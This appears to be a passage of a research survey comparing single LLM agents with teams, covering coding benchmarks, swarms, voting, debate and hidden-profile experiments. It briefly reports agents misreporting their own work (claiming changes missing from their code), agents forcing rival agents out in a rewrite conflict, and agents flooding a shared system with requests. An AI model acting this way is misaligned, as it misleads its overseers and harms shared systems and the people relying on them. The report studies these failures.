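Comparing one agent with a team at equal budgets shows whether the team uses computation better. A customer may care more about how soon the work is done. Suppose one agent repairs a website in 10 hours for $20, and a team does it in 3 hours for $60. The team's extra $40 counts against it in an equal-budget comparison, but it saves seven hours, so the team is the better choice if each hour of delay costs more than about $6. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi treats elapsed time as a resource separate from tokens and money, but the studies above did not use it as their main measure of success.

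Teams are not always faster. In Tran and Kiela's step-by-step design, each worker has to wait for the previous one to finish. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* compared a single agent with a team in a simulation of decisions for a Mars rover. The team had separate agents for telemetry, terrain, risk and planning. It was slower and used more tokens than the single agent, and there was no significant difference in the accuracy of their decisions.

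It is also unclear which budget a study should equalise. In a pilot for their customer-service study, Yang and Shi found that the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. They therefore matched written tokens, since matching the total would mostly have penalised the team for giving several agents the same instructions. But at the prices given earlier for Claude Fable 5.2, reading would make up over 90% of such an agent's bill, ignoring discounts for repeated text. Two systems that write the same amount can therefore differ greatly in cost.

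Comparisons at equal budgets are least informative when the job does not fit into one context window. An agent with a 200,000-token window has to read a million tokens of documents in at least five parts and take notes. It too then answers from summaries, so Tran and Kiela's argument no longer favours it. Five agents could read the parts at the same time, which is one reason Anthropic uses a team for web research. A fair test would compare such a team with one agent that keeps good notes. Kim and colleagues' tasks took an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens, and Tran and Kiela's largest budget was 10,000, so neither study provides much evidence about jobs of this size. The team of 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem worked for little more than a day, and one agent writing at the same pace as each of them would have needed more than three years to write as much.

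## Experiments on agents dividing software work

Most of the comparisons above scored a team on one final answer. In software work, each member's code has to work with everyone else's. To measure how much a team loses by splitting the work, researchers can give the same two tasks to one agent or to two and compare the test results.

### Two features in the same code

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this design, with 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. The researchers, mainly at Stanford University and the software company SAP, published a first version in January 2026. Each task asks for two new features that are compatible but touch the same code. The average feature changes 52 lines.

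In the solo version, one agent writes both features. In the pair version, each agent writes one feature in its own copy of the code. The two agents can message each other at any time, but neither can see the other's work.

When both agents have finished, Git tries to merge their changes. If the result fails the tests, the researchers merge again, this time keeping both agents' lines wherever they conflict. If that fails too, a small language model trained for the purpose resolves the conflicts. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

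One task concerns Jinja, a library for generating web pages. Jinja can group a list of users by city. The first agent has to add an option that controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same place, which they should by default. The second has to add an option to list the groups in reverse order. Both options belong in the same few lines at the top of one function, so Git will report a conflict if the agents edit those lines separately.

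The agents exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about which lines each would edit. To prevent a conflict, the second agent put both options into its version. But it reported that the first option would treat "CA" and "ca" as different places by default, which was wrong. Neither agent noticed, and the task failed. As in the drone engineers' case of feet and metres, one sentence stating the intended value would have been enough to prevent the failure.

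Pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded on 28% of the tasks, compared with 48% for a single GPT-5 agent doing both features. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded on 26% and a single agent on 47%. Three weaker models also did worse in pairs. Across all five models, pairs succeeded about 54% as often as single agents.

These rates are less precise than 652 tasks would suggest. The tasks combine only 199 features, so each feature appears in six or seven tasks on average, and agents that can't write a feature fail every task that includes it.

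A pair can fail because one agent can't write its own feature, so the revised version of the paper looks separately at tasks where each agent can write its feature when working alone. On those tasks, the best models still failed about half the time in pairs.

On 46 tasks that pairs found fairly easy, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some decline is inevitable if each new agent brings another feature that has to work. But if features failed independently, success would have fallen only to 57% with three agents and 47% with four, so the larger teams probably had extra trouble coordinating.

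### What went wrong between the agents

The researchers read the traces of 50 failed pairs to find the causes of failure. They attributed 42% of the failures to wrong expectations, where one agent had announced its plan and the other worked as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent broke a commitment, for example by reporting a change that was missing from its code. In the other 26%, communication broke down, as when an agent never answered a question. With only 50 traces, each share has a margin of error of 12 to 14 points, so wrong expectations may not be the most common cause.

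Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which an agent warned its partner, partly in capitals, that adding a certain text pattern to both copies would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that pattern. The partner's version survived the merge but lacked the curly brackets that the tests required.

Messaging did not significantly change the success rate, although agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on it. Messages did prevent some clashes. After the first, ordinary merge, 20% of GPT-5's tasks passed with messages and 14% without. But the later merging steps repaired most of the clashes, and the final pass rate was 28% with or without messages.

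Khatua and colleagues concluded that agents can agree on where to edit but often fail to agree on what to write. The instructions may have contributed to this. The agents were told to prevent all merge conflicts, coordinate by exact file paths and line numbers, and share their approach, but the instructions did not mention default values or other details of behaviour.

Pairs of agents can misunderstand each other even on tasks that involve no code. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on six-by-six mazes. Two copies of a model each received a map with about half the squares hidden. Together the maps showed the whole maze, and the agents had to agree on every move. For comparison, a single agent received both maps.

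Half of the models were nearly perfect when they worked alone with a complete map. About a third did clearly worse when, still working alone, they got the same information as two half-maps. Almost all did worse in pairs than alone, and the drop was especially large for small models trained to imitate larger ones.

In one failure, two copies of Grok 3 described squares by their coordinates, but one gave the row first and the other the column. The start at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5) look the same either way, so the mismatch was hard to notice. A weaker model did much better when a stronger one handled the first few messages before handing over to it. Much of the loss may therefore come from the opening of the conversation, when the agents have to agree on what their words mean.

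### How human pairs did

The revised CooperBench paper, which appeared in October 2026, adds a direct comparison with people. Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same limits on coordination, and agents solved three out of ten. Khatua and colleagues conclude that the overhead of splitting the work is not the root cause of the agents' difficulty.

The published summary doesn't say how many developers took part, how experienced they were, how much time they had or how the researchers chose the tasks. If the figures come from just ten tasks, a gap this large would still be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.02), but the human success rate could be as low as 60%.

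The choice of tasks could matter more. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) excluded 183 of the 652 tasks from their own tests as broken. If nobody can pass those, people attempting a large random sample would succeed at most 72% of the time. So either the human pairs worked on a selected or repaired set, or they attempted few tasks, or some of the 183 are solvable. Without those 183 tasks, GPT-5 pairs would also score higher, up to 39% instead of 28%, though the single agent's score would rise in the same proportion.

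A solo score for the developers would also help show whether people lose anything by splitting the work. If one developer working alone would solve every task, people do lose something, though much less than agents do. The result is good evidence that two people can divide small, overlapping changes and merge them reliably. It provides little evidence about whether the second person was worth the expense, or about how teams of ten would perform.

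### The May 2026 rerun

In May 2026 the CooperBench project reran all 652 tasks with GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The benchmark's developers ran the tasks, so this isn't an independent replication. The rerun tested two new arrangements. In the first, the two agents shared a Git repository and could fetch each other's code. In the second, a lead agent and a member agent shared a task list and a folder, and the lead had to combine the two features before submitting.

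| Arrangement | Passed | Published rate | Share of all 652 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair with a shared repository | 329 of 645 | 51% | 50% | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 362 of 652 | 56% | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Structured team | 390 of 636 | 61% | 60% | 4 min 23 s |
| Structured team without formal requests | 403 of 651 | 62% | 62% | 4 min 6 s |

The published rates have different denominators because some tasks produced no result, including 16 for the structured team. If tasks without a result count as failures, the team's lead over one agent shrinks from about six points to four. A four-point lead in a single run could be luck, although the team also led by six points when the researchers removed a formal system for sending requests and replies.

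Results in an earlier trial on 50 tasks varied between runs and between agent programs. In CooperBench's *team harness ablation report*, one agent passed 48% of the tasks and a pair with a shared repository passed 56%. When the project ran the same tasks again, one agent passed 54% and the pair 50%. With a different agent program, CooperBench (2026) measured pass rates of 56% for one agent, 42% for the pair and 58% for a structured team.

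In the trial, pairs that could only send messages passed 26% of the tasks, far below the single agent. The structured team passed 31 of 50 tasks, but only 20 without its task list and 15 without its shared folder. Agents evidently gained more from seeing each other's code than from talking about it.

The new merge test also differed in that it tested one agent's version alone if the two agents' changes clashed. Only 13% of the shared-repository pairs merged cleanly, but 51% passed, so in at least about three quarters of the passes, the tested code was one agent's version that already combined both features. In the structured team, the lead was responsible for combining them and typically worked for another 2 minutes and 12 seconds after its partner had finished.

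That extra work cancelled the gain in speed. Based on median times, the productivity multiplier was about 0.94 for the structured team and about 1.01 for the pair with a shared repository, so two agents produced roughly as much accepted work per minute as one. The true multipliers are probably a little lower, because the single agent ran on busier computers.

However, these tasks are close to the worst case for dividing work. In the median task, the two features change exactly the same files, and no task has features in entirely separate files. A human manager would often give both features to one person.

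### Better divisions and enforced rules

*When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) tests a program called Co-Coder, which groups files by how closely they depend on each other and assigns the groups to different agents. On a benchmark in which agents write small, complete projects, Co-Coder's teams passed 68% of tests, compared with 57% for one agent working through the files in order. The teams took 442 seconds instead of 800 and cost 18 cents instead of 25.

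Dividing the same projects file by file brought almost no benefit because the agents wrote interfaces that did not match. The pass rate was 58%, and the work took 806 seconds. Teams in Claude Code that divided the work themselves were faster than one agent, but their pass rate was only 54%. Human firms also depend on someone separating the modules well.

When code can't be separated, agents have to keep their agreements with each other. Du and colleagues built a system in which agents propose working rules after something goes wrong, such as having a second agent review any change to a shared interface. Once the team adopts a rule, the system enforces it. The researchers then gave rules from earlier projects to new agents that had no memory of those projects. The new agents' code behaved correctly in 25% of tests with no rules, 35% when the agents could read the rules, and 41% when the system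 also enforced them.

The larger part of the study used ten software projects and three models. A single agent completed 8% of the required pieces of work, an ordinary team of eight completed 16%, and a team with enforced rules completed 20%. All had the same number of scheduled steps, but the ordinary team used 13 times as many tokens as the single agent, while the team with enforced rules used about twice as many as the single agent.

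On 47 CooperBench tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, a single agent passed 26, a pair without enforced rules passed 13, and a pair with enforced rules passed 28. The second pair's two-task lead over the single agent is too small to mean much, but the rules seem to have removed most of the disadvantage of working in a pair.

### Swarms of 10 to 80 agents

Anthropic tested much larger teams in August 2026. In one experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular sections of code.

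With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. But the independent agents were told to search only the core code, and roughly half of the swarm's findings lay outside it. Dividing all the swarm's tokens by only its findings in the core code gives about 200,000 tokens per flaw, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on that basis.

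The swarm's advantage seems to have come mainly from its freedom to search wherever flaws were easiest to find. Its members also built their own tools and specialised in certain kinds of flaw. The swarm found 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, although Anthropic calls the methods complementary because they had only those 12 findings in common.

In Anthropic's second experiment, swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, a task that made them depend on each other's work. Each agent had its own computer, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. Agents submitted changes as pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change into the main code.

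As the swarms grew, a smaller share of pull requests were merged into the main code. The share fell steeply for the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively, and most were left unmerged. The agents' changes often conflicted and were then abandoned. This resembles the pattern Brooks described, though these agents had been on the project from the start and nobody had to train newcomers.

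Newer models merged most of their pull requests even in swarms of 80 agents. To see how, Anthropic measured code sharing, the proportion of lines in an agent's files that other agents had written. An agent that wrote 900 lines of a 1,000-line file has a score of 10% for that file. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had very low scores, so each agent mostly kept to its own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code.

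None of the swarms made a good game. The games ran at speeds unsuitable for people and had incomprehensible controls. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. A high merge rate therefore shows only that the agents' changes got into the program. An agent that adds a separate file to a bad game also scores well.

### Whether newer models coordinate better

CooperBench allows a rough comparison across models. The last column gives the pair's success rate as a share of the single agent's.

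| Model and tasks | How the two agents worked | One agent | Two agents | Two relative to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, all tasks | Messages only | 48% | 28% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all tasks | Messages only | 47% | 26% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 47 tasks | Ordinary pair | 55% | 28% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5, 50 tasks | Messages only | 48% | 26% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5, all tasks | Shared repository | 56% | 50% | 91% |
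| GPT-5.5, all tasks | Lead, task list and shared folder | 56% | 60% | 108% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 47 tasks | Enforced rules | 55% | 60% | 108% |

When agents could only exchange messages, working in pairs reduced GPT-5.5's performance at least as much as it had reduced GPT-5's. The rerun's stricter merge test may explain part of this, since it did not keep both agents' lines when they conflicted. But the large improvements came when the agents could share code, or when software or a lead took charge of combining it.

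Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested Opus 4.8, one of the models that kept to their own files in the game. The study's 155 tasks rule out that strategy. In some, two developers want changes to the same lines. For example, one asks for a list to be sorted in descending order, and the other asks for the sort to ignore capitalization. In others, one agent writes a function that the other agent's code has to use, so both agents need to use the same data format.

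A single Opus 4.8 agent that knew both requests succeeded on 62% of the tasks with colliding changes and 86% of those with a shared interface. Two agents that did not know about each other succeeded on 16% and 57%, respectively. The 16% figure is low partly because the researchers kept only collisions where simply merging two correct solutions fails.

Telling the agents about each other did not help significantly, and letting them send messages recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents usually discussed the right subjects, but they read messages late or never, or agreed on a design and then built something else, much like the pairs in the original CooperBench study. When they took turns, each starting from the other's finished code, they succeeded on around half of the tasks.

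Opus 4.8's high merge rate in the game probably comes more from avoiding shared files than from better coordination. Avoiding shared files is often sensible, for people as well as agents, but it fails when two people want changes in the same place or when two modules have to agree on a format. Sonnet 5 may be a real improvement, but the evidence is one set of merge rates from low-quality games.

Agents can coordinate well when a game's rules settle most of the details. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), coding agents achieved the best coordination scores so far in two cooperative games, Overcooked V2 and Yokai. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, they averaged up to 21.9 points when playing with each other. This was higher than the 17.5 reached by earlier systems based on language models, but lower than the scores of specialised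 game-playing programs.

Newer models improved most clearly in Anthropic's third experiment, which tested how agents deal with a conflict that no merge can solve. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran this 120 times per model, for up to four hours each. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, and 98% of those with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

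Agents usually reached a truce only after recognising that their colleagues were following different instructions and were not simply hostile. In many of the successful runs, they then asked a person to decide. Some truces came only after one agent had won by force, and Anthropic found that the more capable models were not consistently more cooperative.

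## Experiments on voting, debate and pooled information among agents

Agents that divide a job have to agree on how the parts fit together, while agents that all do the same small part only have to compare answers. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this redundancy to complete more than a million steps in a row without a mistake.

### One small step per agent

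The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

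Meyerson and colleagues assigned each move to a separate agent. Each agent received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned the next move and the new position, which went to the next agent. No agent saw the rest of the history.

The software discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. The researchers had first tried to repair badly formatted answers, but these often came from confused reasoning. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones.

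The remaining answers count as votes, and the software keeps asking for more until one answer leads every other by k votes. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong votes agree. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by k. If it has w wrong votes, it has w + k right ones, and its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now swap right and wrong throughout. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer ahead by k, and its probability is p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). Each sequence that elects the right answer is therefore (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. One answer always wins eventually, so

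probability that the right answer wins = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million steps, so a job of a million steps fails about 1% of the time. Without voting, it would practically never succeed. Each step takes just over four votes on average. A simple majority of seven would use more votes and go wrong about 33 times as often, because the lead rule adds votes only when the early ones disagree. Raising k by one divides the error rate by 99, so much longer jobs need only slightly more votes per step.

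The real run used k = 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Every move was right. Most steps needed only three votes, though one took 18 rounds.

The formula assumes that p is the same at every step. If the model had only a 40% chance of getting one particular step right, requiring a lead of three votes would pick the right answer there 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of four only 16%. A wrong answer at that step would make the whole job fail. There were signs of such steps even in this puzzle, where the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would produce, although discarding suspect answers removed some of these cases. More generally, according to Fortuna and Bertalanič, as one model casts more votes, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

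### What carries over to engineering

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well because the steps are known in advance, each has one right answer, and software can tell whether two answers match. The agents' instructions also included the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program would solve the puzzle at once, but they wanted to test whether agents can carry out a known plan reliably.

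In engineering, working out the steps is a large part of the job. Two good engineers also seldom write identical code, so a vote can't rely on counting matching answers. Software can compare the programs' outputs instead, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but only after someone has decided exactly what the program should do.

The method should also work for routine tasks whose answers can be compared, such as extracting the price and date from each of 10,000 invoices. Discarding a confused agent's answer and starting afresh, instead of repairing it, may be useful more widely. So may voting on small pieces, as in the 100-part job. With a 1% error rate, agents that each wrote 1,000 moves before voting would cost more than 10,000 times as much by Meyerson and colleagues' formula, because a complete sequence would hardly ever be right. The researchers have also had agents vote on how to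 split up a multiplication of large numbers, with promising but preliminary results.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

If copies of one model share blind spots, a team might do better with models from several companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how often different models make the same mistakes. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. In a second set of 349 models, with more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

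Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models. In the first data set, Kim, Garg and colleagues' regression implies that two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy agree on about 74% of their shared errors, compared with about 52% for two models one standard deviation below average.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions even if they are independent, so raw agreement makes good models look alike. The researchers corrected for this:

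similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of zero means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

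Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of this, because two good models that both answer such a question correctly would seem to share an error. Both studies also used multiple-choice tests and models from early 2025 or before. But newer work also found shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The vote counted weak and strong models equally, which is probably another reason it did worse than the best model.

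*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates two kinds of error in rough numerical estimates. When one model answers the same question repeatedly, its answers scatter independently around their average, and averaging removes the scatter. But that average is usually wrong too, and different models' averages tend to be wrong in the same direction. The correlation between models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme questions counted for less, and it was not clearly higher within a model family. Voting worked in the Towers of Hanoi task because most errors there were scatter.

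Instructing copies of a model to think differently doesn't seem to reduce their shared errors either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving each voter its own strategy for competition mathematics, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, did not help.

### Copies that make the same choice

Agents also resemble each other when there is no right answer. Eighteen of Anthropic's 30 agents gave their branches the same name, although they could have chosen almost any name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a swarm of agents had to make something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light to draw pictures) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could tell each other what they were doing, but those with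 similar projects still ran into similar failures.

A duplicate title does little harm, but agents with identical habits can also overload a system they share. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they ran programs that flooded it with requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

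These are individual observations of Claude models that started in the same situation. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude, but still less than people would. A team can also create some variety by giving each agent a different starting point, which takes almost no extra effort.

### Debate against voting

Debate is meant to get more out of several answers than a vote can. Each agent first answers alone, then reads the others' answers and may change its own. After a few rounds the agents usually vote. A debating team that beats a single agent may therefore owe its success to the vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two effects by also counting the votes before any debate. They used five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, from arithmetic to medicine. The table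 shows average accuracy:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Five agents vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds, everyone reads everyone | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds, everyone reads everyone | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds, one agent combines the answers | 65.5% | 60.9% |

All of the gain came from voting, and debate then reduced it. With Qwen, though, the gap between voting and debate comes mainly from the arithmetic questions, on which voting scored 99% and five rounds of debate scored 67%. On the other six sets, voting and two rounds of debate scored almost the same.

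Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. Suppose each of five agents is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers an agent reads are right, so discussion leaves its chance of being right at 60%. A vote among the five would be right 68% of the time if they answered independently, but only 60% of the time if discussion had brought them all to the same answer.

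The researchers also tested a version of debate, impossible in practice, in which any agent that found the right answer had to keep it. Average accuracy rose to between 82% and 84%. Some agents had evidently found the right answer in ordinary debates and then given it up.

The outcome of a debate depends on whether agents can tell a good argument from a bad one. Hu and colleagues, as described in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), proved that debate can beat a vote under certain assumptions. In tests on legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) reports that debating until everyone agreed generally beat voting for models with 30 billion or more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Voting was clearly better for models with 8 billion, which tended to adopt the first or most common answer uncritically. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not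 Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) gave both methods the same maximum budget and found debate only slightly better on average, because it spoiled nearly as many answers as it corrected. Debate may well be more useful among today's strongest models, but none of these studies tested them.

### Teams that overrule their best member

A majority vote rejects the right answer when only a minority of agents gives it. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three models from different companies debated general-knowledge, science and mathematics questions. The majority was right in 74.3% of 1,754 debates, and only a minority was right in another 10%.

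In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents without assigned roles defer to the one who knows most about the question. Four agents discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. Some problems came from research on human teams, such as ranking 15 items by their usefulness after a shipwreck. For these, one agent received the expert reasoning behind the correct ranking. Other problems came from AI benchmarks, where the teams mixed models as capable as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 with weaker ones.

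The teams did worse than their best member even when the researchers told them which member that was. On the benchmarks, they fell short by between 6.3% and 41.1% of the best member's score. At the upper end, a team whose best member scores 50% alone would score about 29%. Naming the best member helped only a little, so the main difficulty was using that member's knowledge.

The transcripts suggest that the agents looked for compromises. If an expert ranks the water first and three colleagues rank it ninth, a compromise might put it fifth, where none of them believes it belongs. Teams compromised more as they grew, and those that compromised more did worse. The same habit protected them from sabotage, so one agent instructed to mislead the others did little damage.

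Pappu and colleagues, who did not test human teams, contrast this with earlier studies in which human teams matched their expert once they knew who it was. Human teams also usually fall short of their best member when nobody tells them who that is. The voting rule may have made the task harder for the agents, since an expert had to persuade the other agents as well as be right. A developer who knows which model is best at a task can avoid the problem by letting that model decide.

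### Facts that only one member knows

Sometimes no member of a group is the expert because each knows a different part of the answer. Garold Stasser and William Titus began studying this in 1985 with groups that had to choose a student president. The facts that everybody received favoured the wrong candidate. Other facts went to only one person each, and together they showed who was best. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile.

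Groups have difficulty pooling information partly because a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. According to *Consilience* (2026), a 2012 analysis of many such studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups spent much more of their discussion on shared facts, and that they were less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

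In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave groups of agents 65 problems of this kind. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a huge fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

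Across 15 models, groups of agents with different information were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The agents could usually combine the facts once one of the group had mentioned them, but they did not ask what the others knew and settled early on the answer the shared facts suggested. Larger groups did worse. The researchers had not told the agents that their information differed. A simple set of rules for the discussion improved the results considerably.

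Li and colleagues also gave three of the problems to people:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between partial and full information for groups of people and 31% for groups of GPT-4.1 agents, so both left much of their knowledge unused. The comparison is imprecise because it covers only three problems, and GPT-4.1 is an old model.

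Anthropic ran a similar test in 2026 with groups of four agents that chose between two options, such as two job candidates. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Each model took part in 400 discussions, so the lead of Mythos 5 is far too large to be luck, which suggests that this weakness is not permanent. But even the Mythos 5 groups did worse than a single agent with all the facts, which was right nearly every time. If all the facts fit into one context window, it is safer to give them to one agent.

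More trust in colleagues would help with a hidden profile, but it can also do harm. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar from contradictions between them. Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accuracy as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Mythos 5 therefore did well both at listening to a lone colleague and at doubting one. Anthropic warns that simply making agents more trusting or more sceptical would fix one problem and worsen the other.

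### Accuracy and group size in the Flag Game

In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026), of Harvard University and NTT Research, studied how beliefs spread when each agent sees only part of the evidence. They picked one of 28 national flags and showed each agent a rectangle covering one sixteenth of its area. Each agent then guessed the country. In the main version, the agents next talked in pairs, giving their guess and a one-sentence reason.

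With GPT-4o agents, the average accuracy after discussion rose with group size up to 16 agents and then fell. The kind of failure also changed:

| Agents | Agreed on the right country | Agreed on a wrong country | Split between two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

The ranges reflect stricter and looser definitions of agreement. The remaining games ended with guesses scattered among many countries. Each row is based on about 40 games, so the fall in correct agreement could be due to chance, but the shift from agreement on wrong answers to lasting splits is too large to be.

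In one example, agents each see part of the French flag and try to name the country. If there are four agents, they may all see pieces that fit several countries, and one early guess can win because the others repeat it. In a group of 16, somebody will probably see the blue stripe and convince the others. In a group of 64, many will also see only red and white, which fits Peru, and will keep arguing for Peru however often they hear otherwise.

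Pavlova and Tanaka give a formula for this. If a fraction a of the possible pieces is decisive for a country, the chance that none of N agents holds such a piece is (1 − a)^N. In the version they compared with their results, a is about 29% for the true country and 16% for its rival. The chance that nobody holds a decisive piece for the true country is then 25% with four agents and 0.4% with 16. The same chance for the rival also falls, from 50% to 6%, so a large group nearly always contains stubborn members on both sides.

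Good evidence also had less effect in larger groups. When the researchers gave one agent in eight a piece that clearly identified the flag, average accuracy rose by 40 points in groups of eight but by about 17 in groups of 128.

How much weight agents should give each other's guesses depended on how they communicated. Instructions to take those guesses seriously raised accuracy from 54% to 81% when all eight agents could see each other's current guesses. When agents talked in pairs, the strongest such instructions lowered accuracy, because an agent could hear the same mistake from several others in turn.

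When everyone could see everyone's guesses, teams that mixed GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.4 did better than teams of either model alone. The two models were about equally accurate on their own but made different kinds of errors. GPT-4o's wrong guesses usually fitted the piece it had seen. GPT-5.4 misread its piece more often but was better at finding a country that fitted both its own piece and what it had heard. Neither model lowered the team average, unlike the weaker models in the mixed teams of the Google and MIT study.

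## Experiments on agents that check other agents' work

A team can have one agent review another's work instead of having agents vote or debate. The reviewer's catch rate is the share of errors it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound work it rejects.

Suppose a team of agents writes 100 changes to a program, and 20 of them are faulty. The table shows what different reviewers would let through:

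| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Sound changes accepted | Faulty changes accepted | Faulty share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | No review | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 80% | 5% | 76 | 4 | 5% |
| 20% | 5% | 76 | 16 | 17% |
| 80% | 40% | 48 | 4 | 8% |
| 60% | 60% | 32 | 8 | 20% |

The last reviewer catches most of the errors only because it rejects most of the work, whether or not it is faulty. The work it accepts is as faulty as unreviewed work.

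Models with the same catch rate can have very different false-alarm rates. In *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026), four models looked for cheating in tests of trading strategies on past prices. Three caught every rigged test, but their false-alarm rates on clean tests differed by as much as 79 percentage points.

### Easy errors and errors that survived testing

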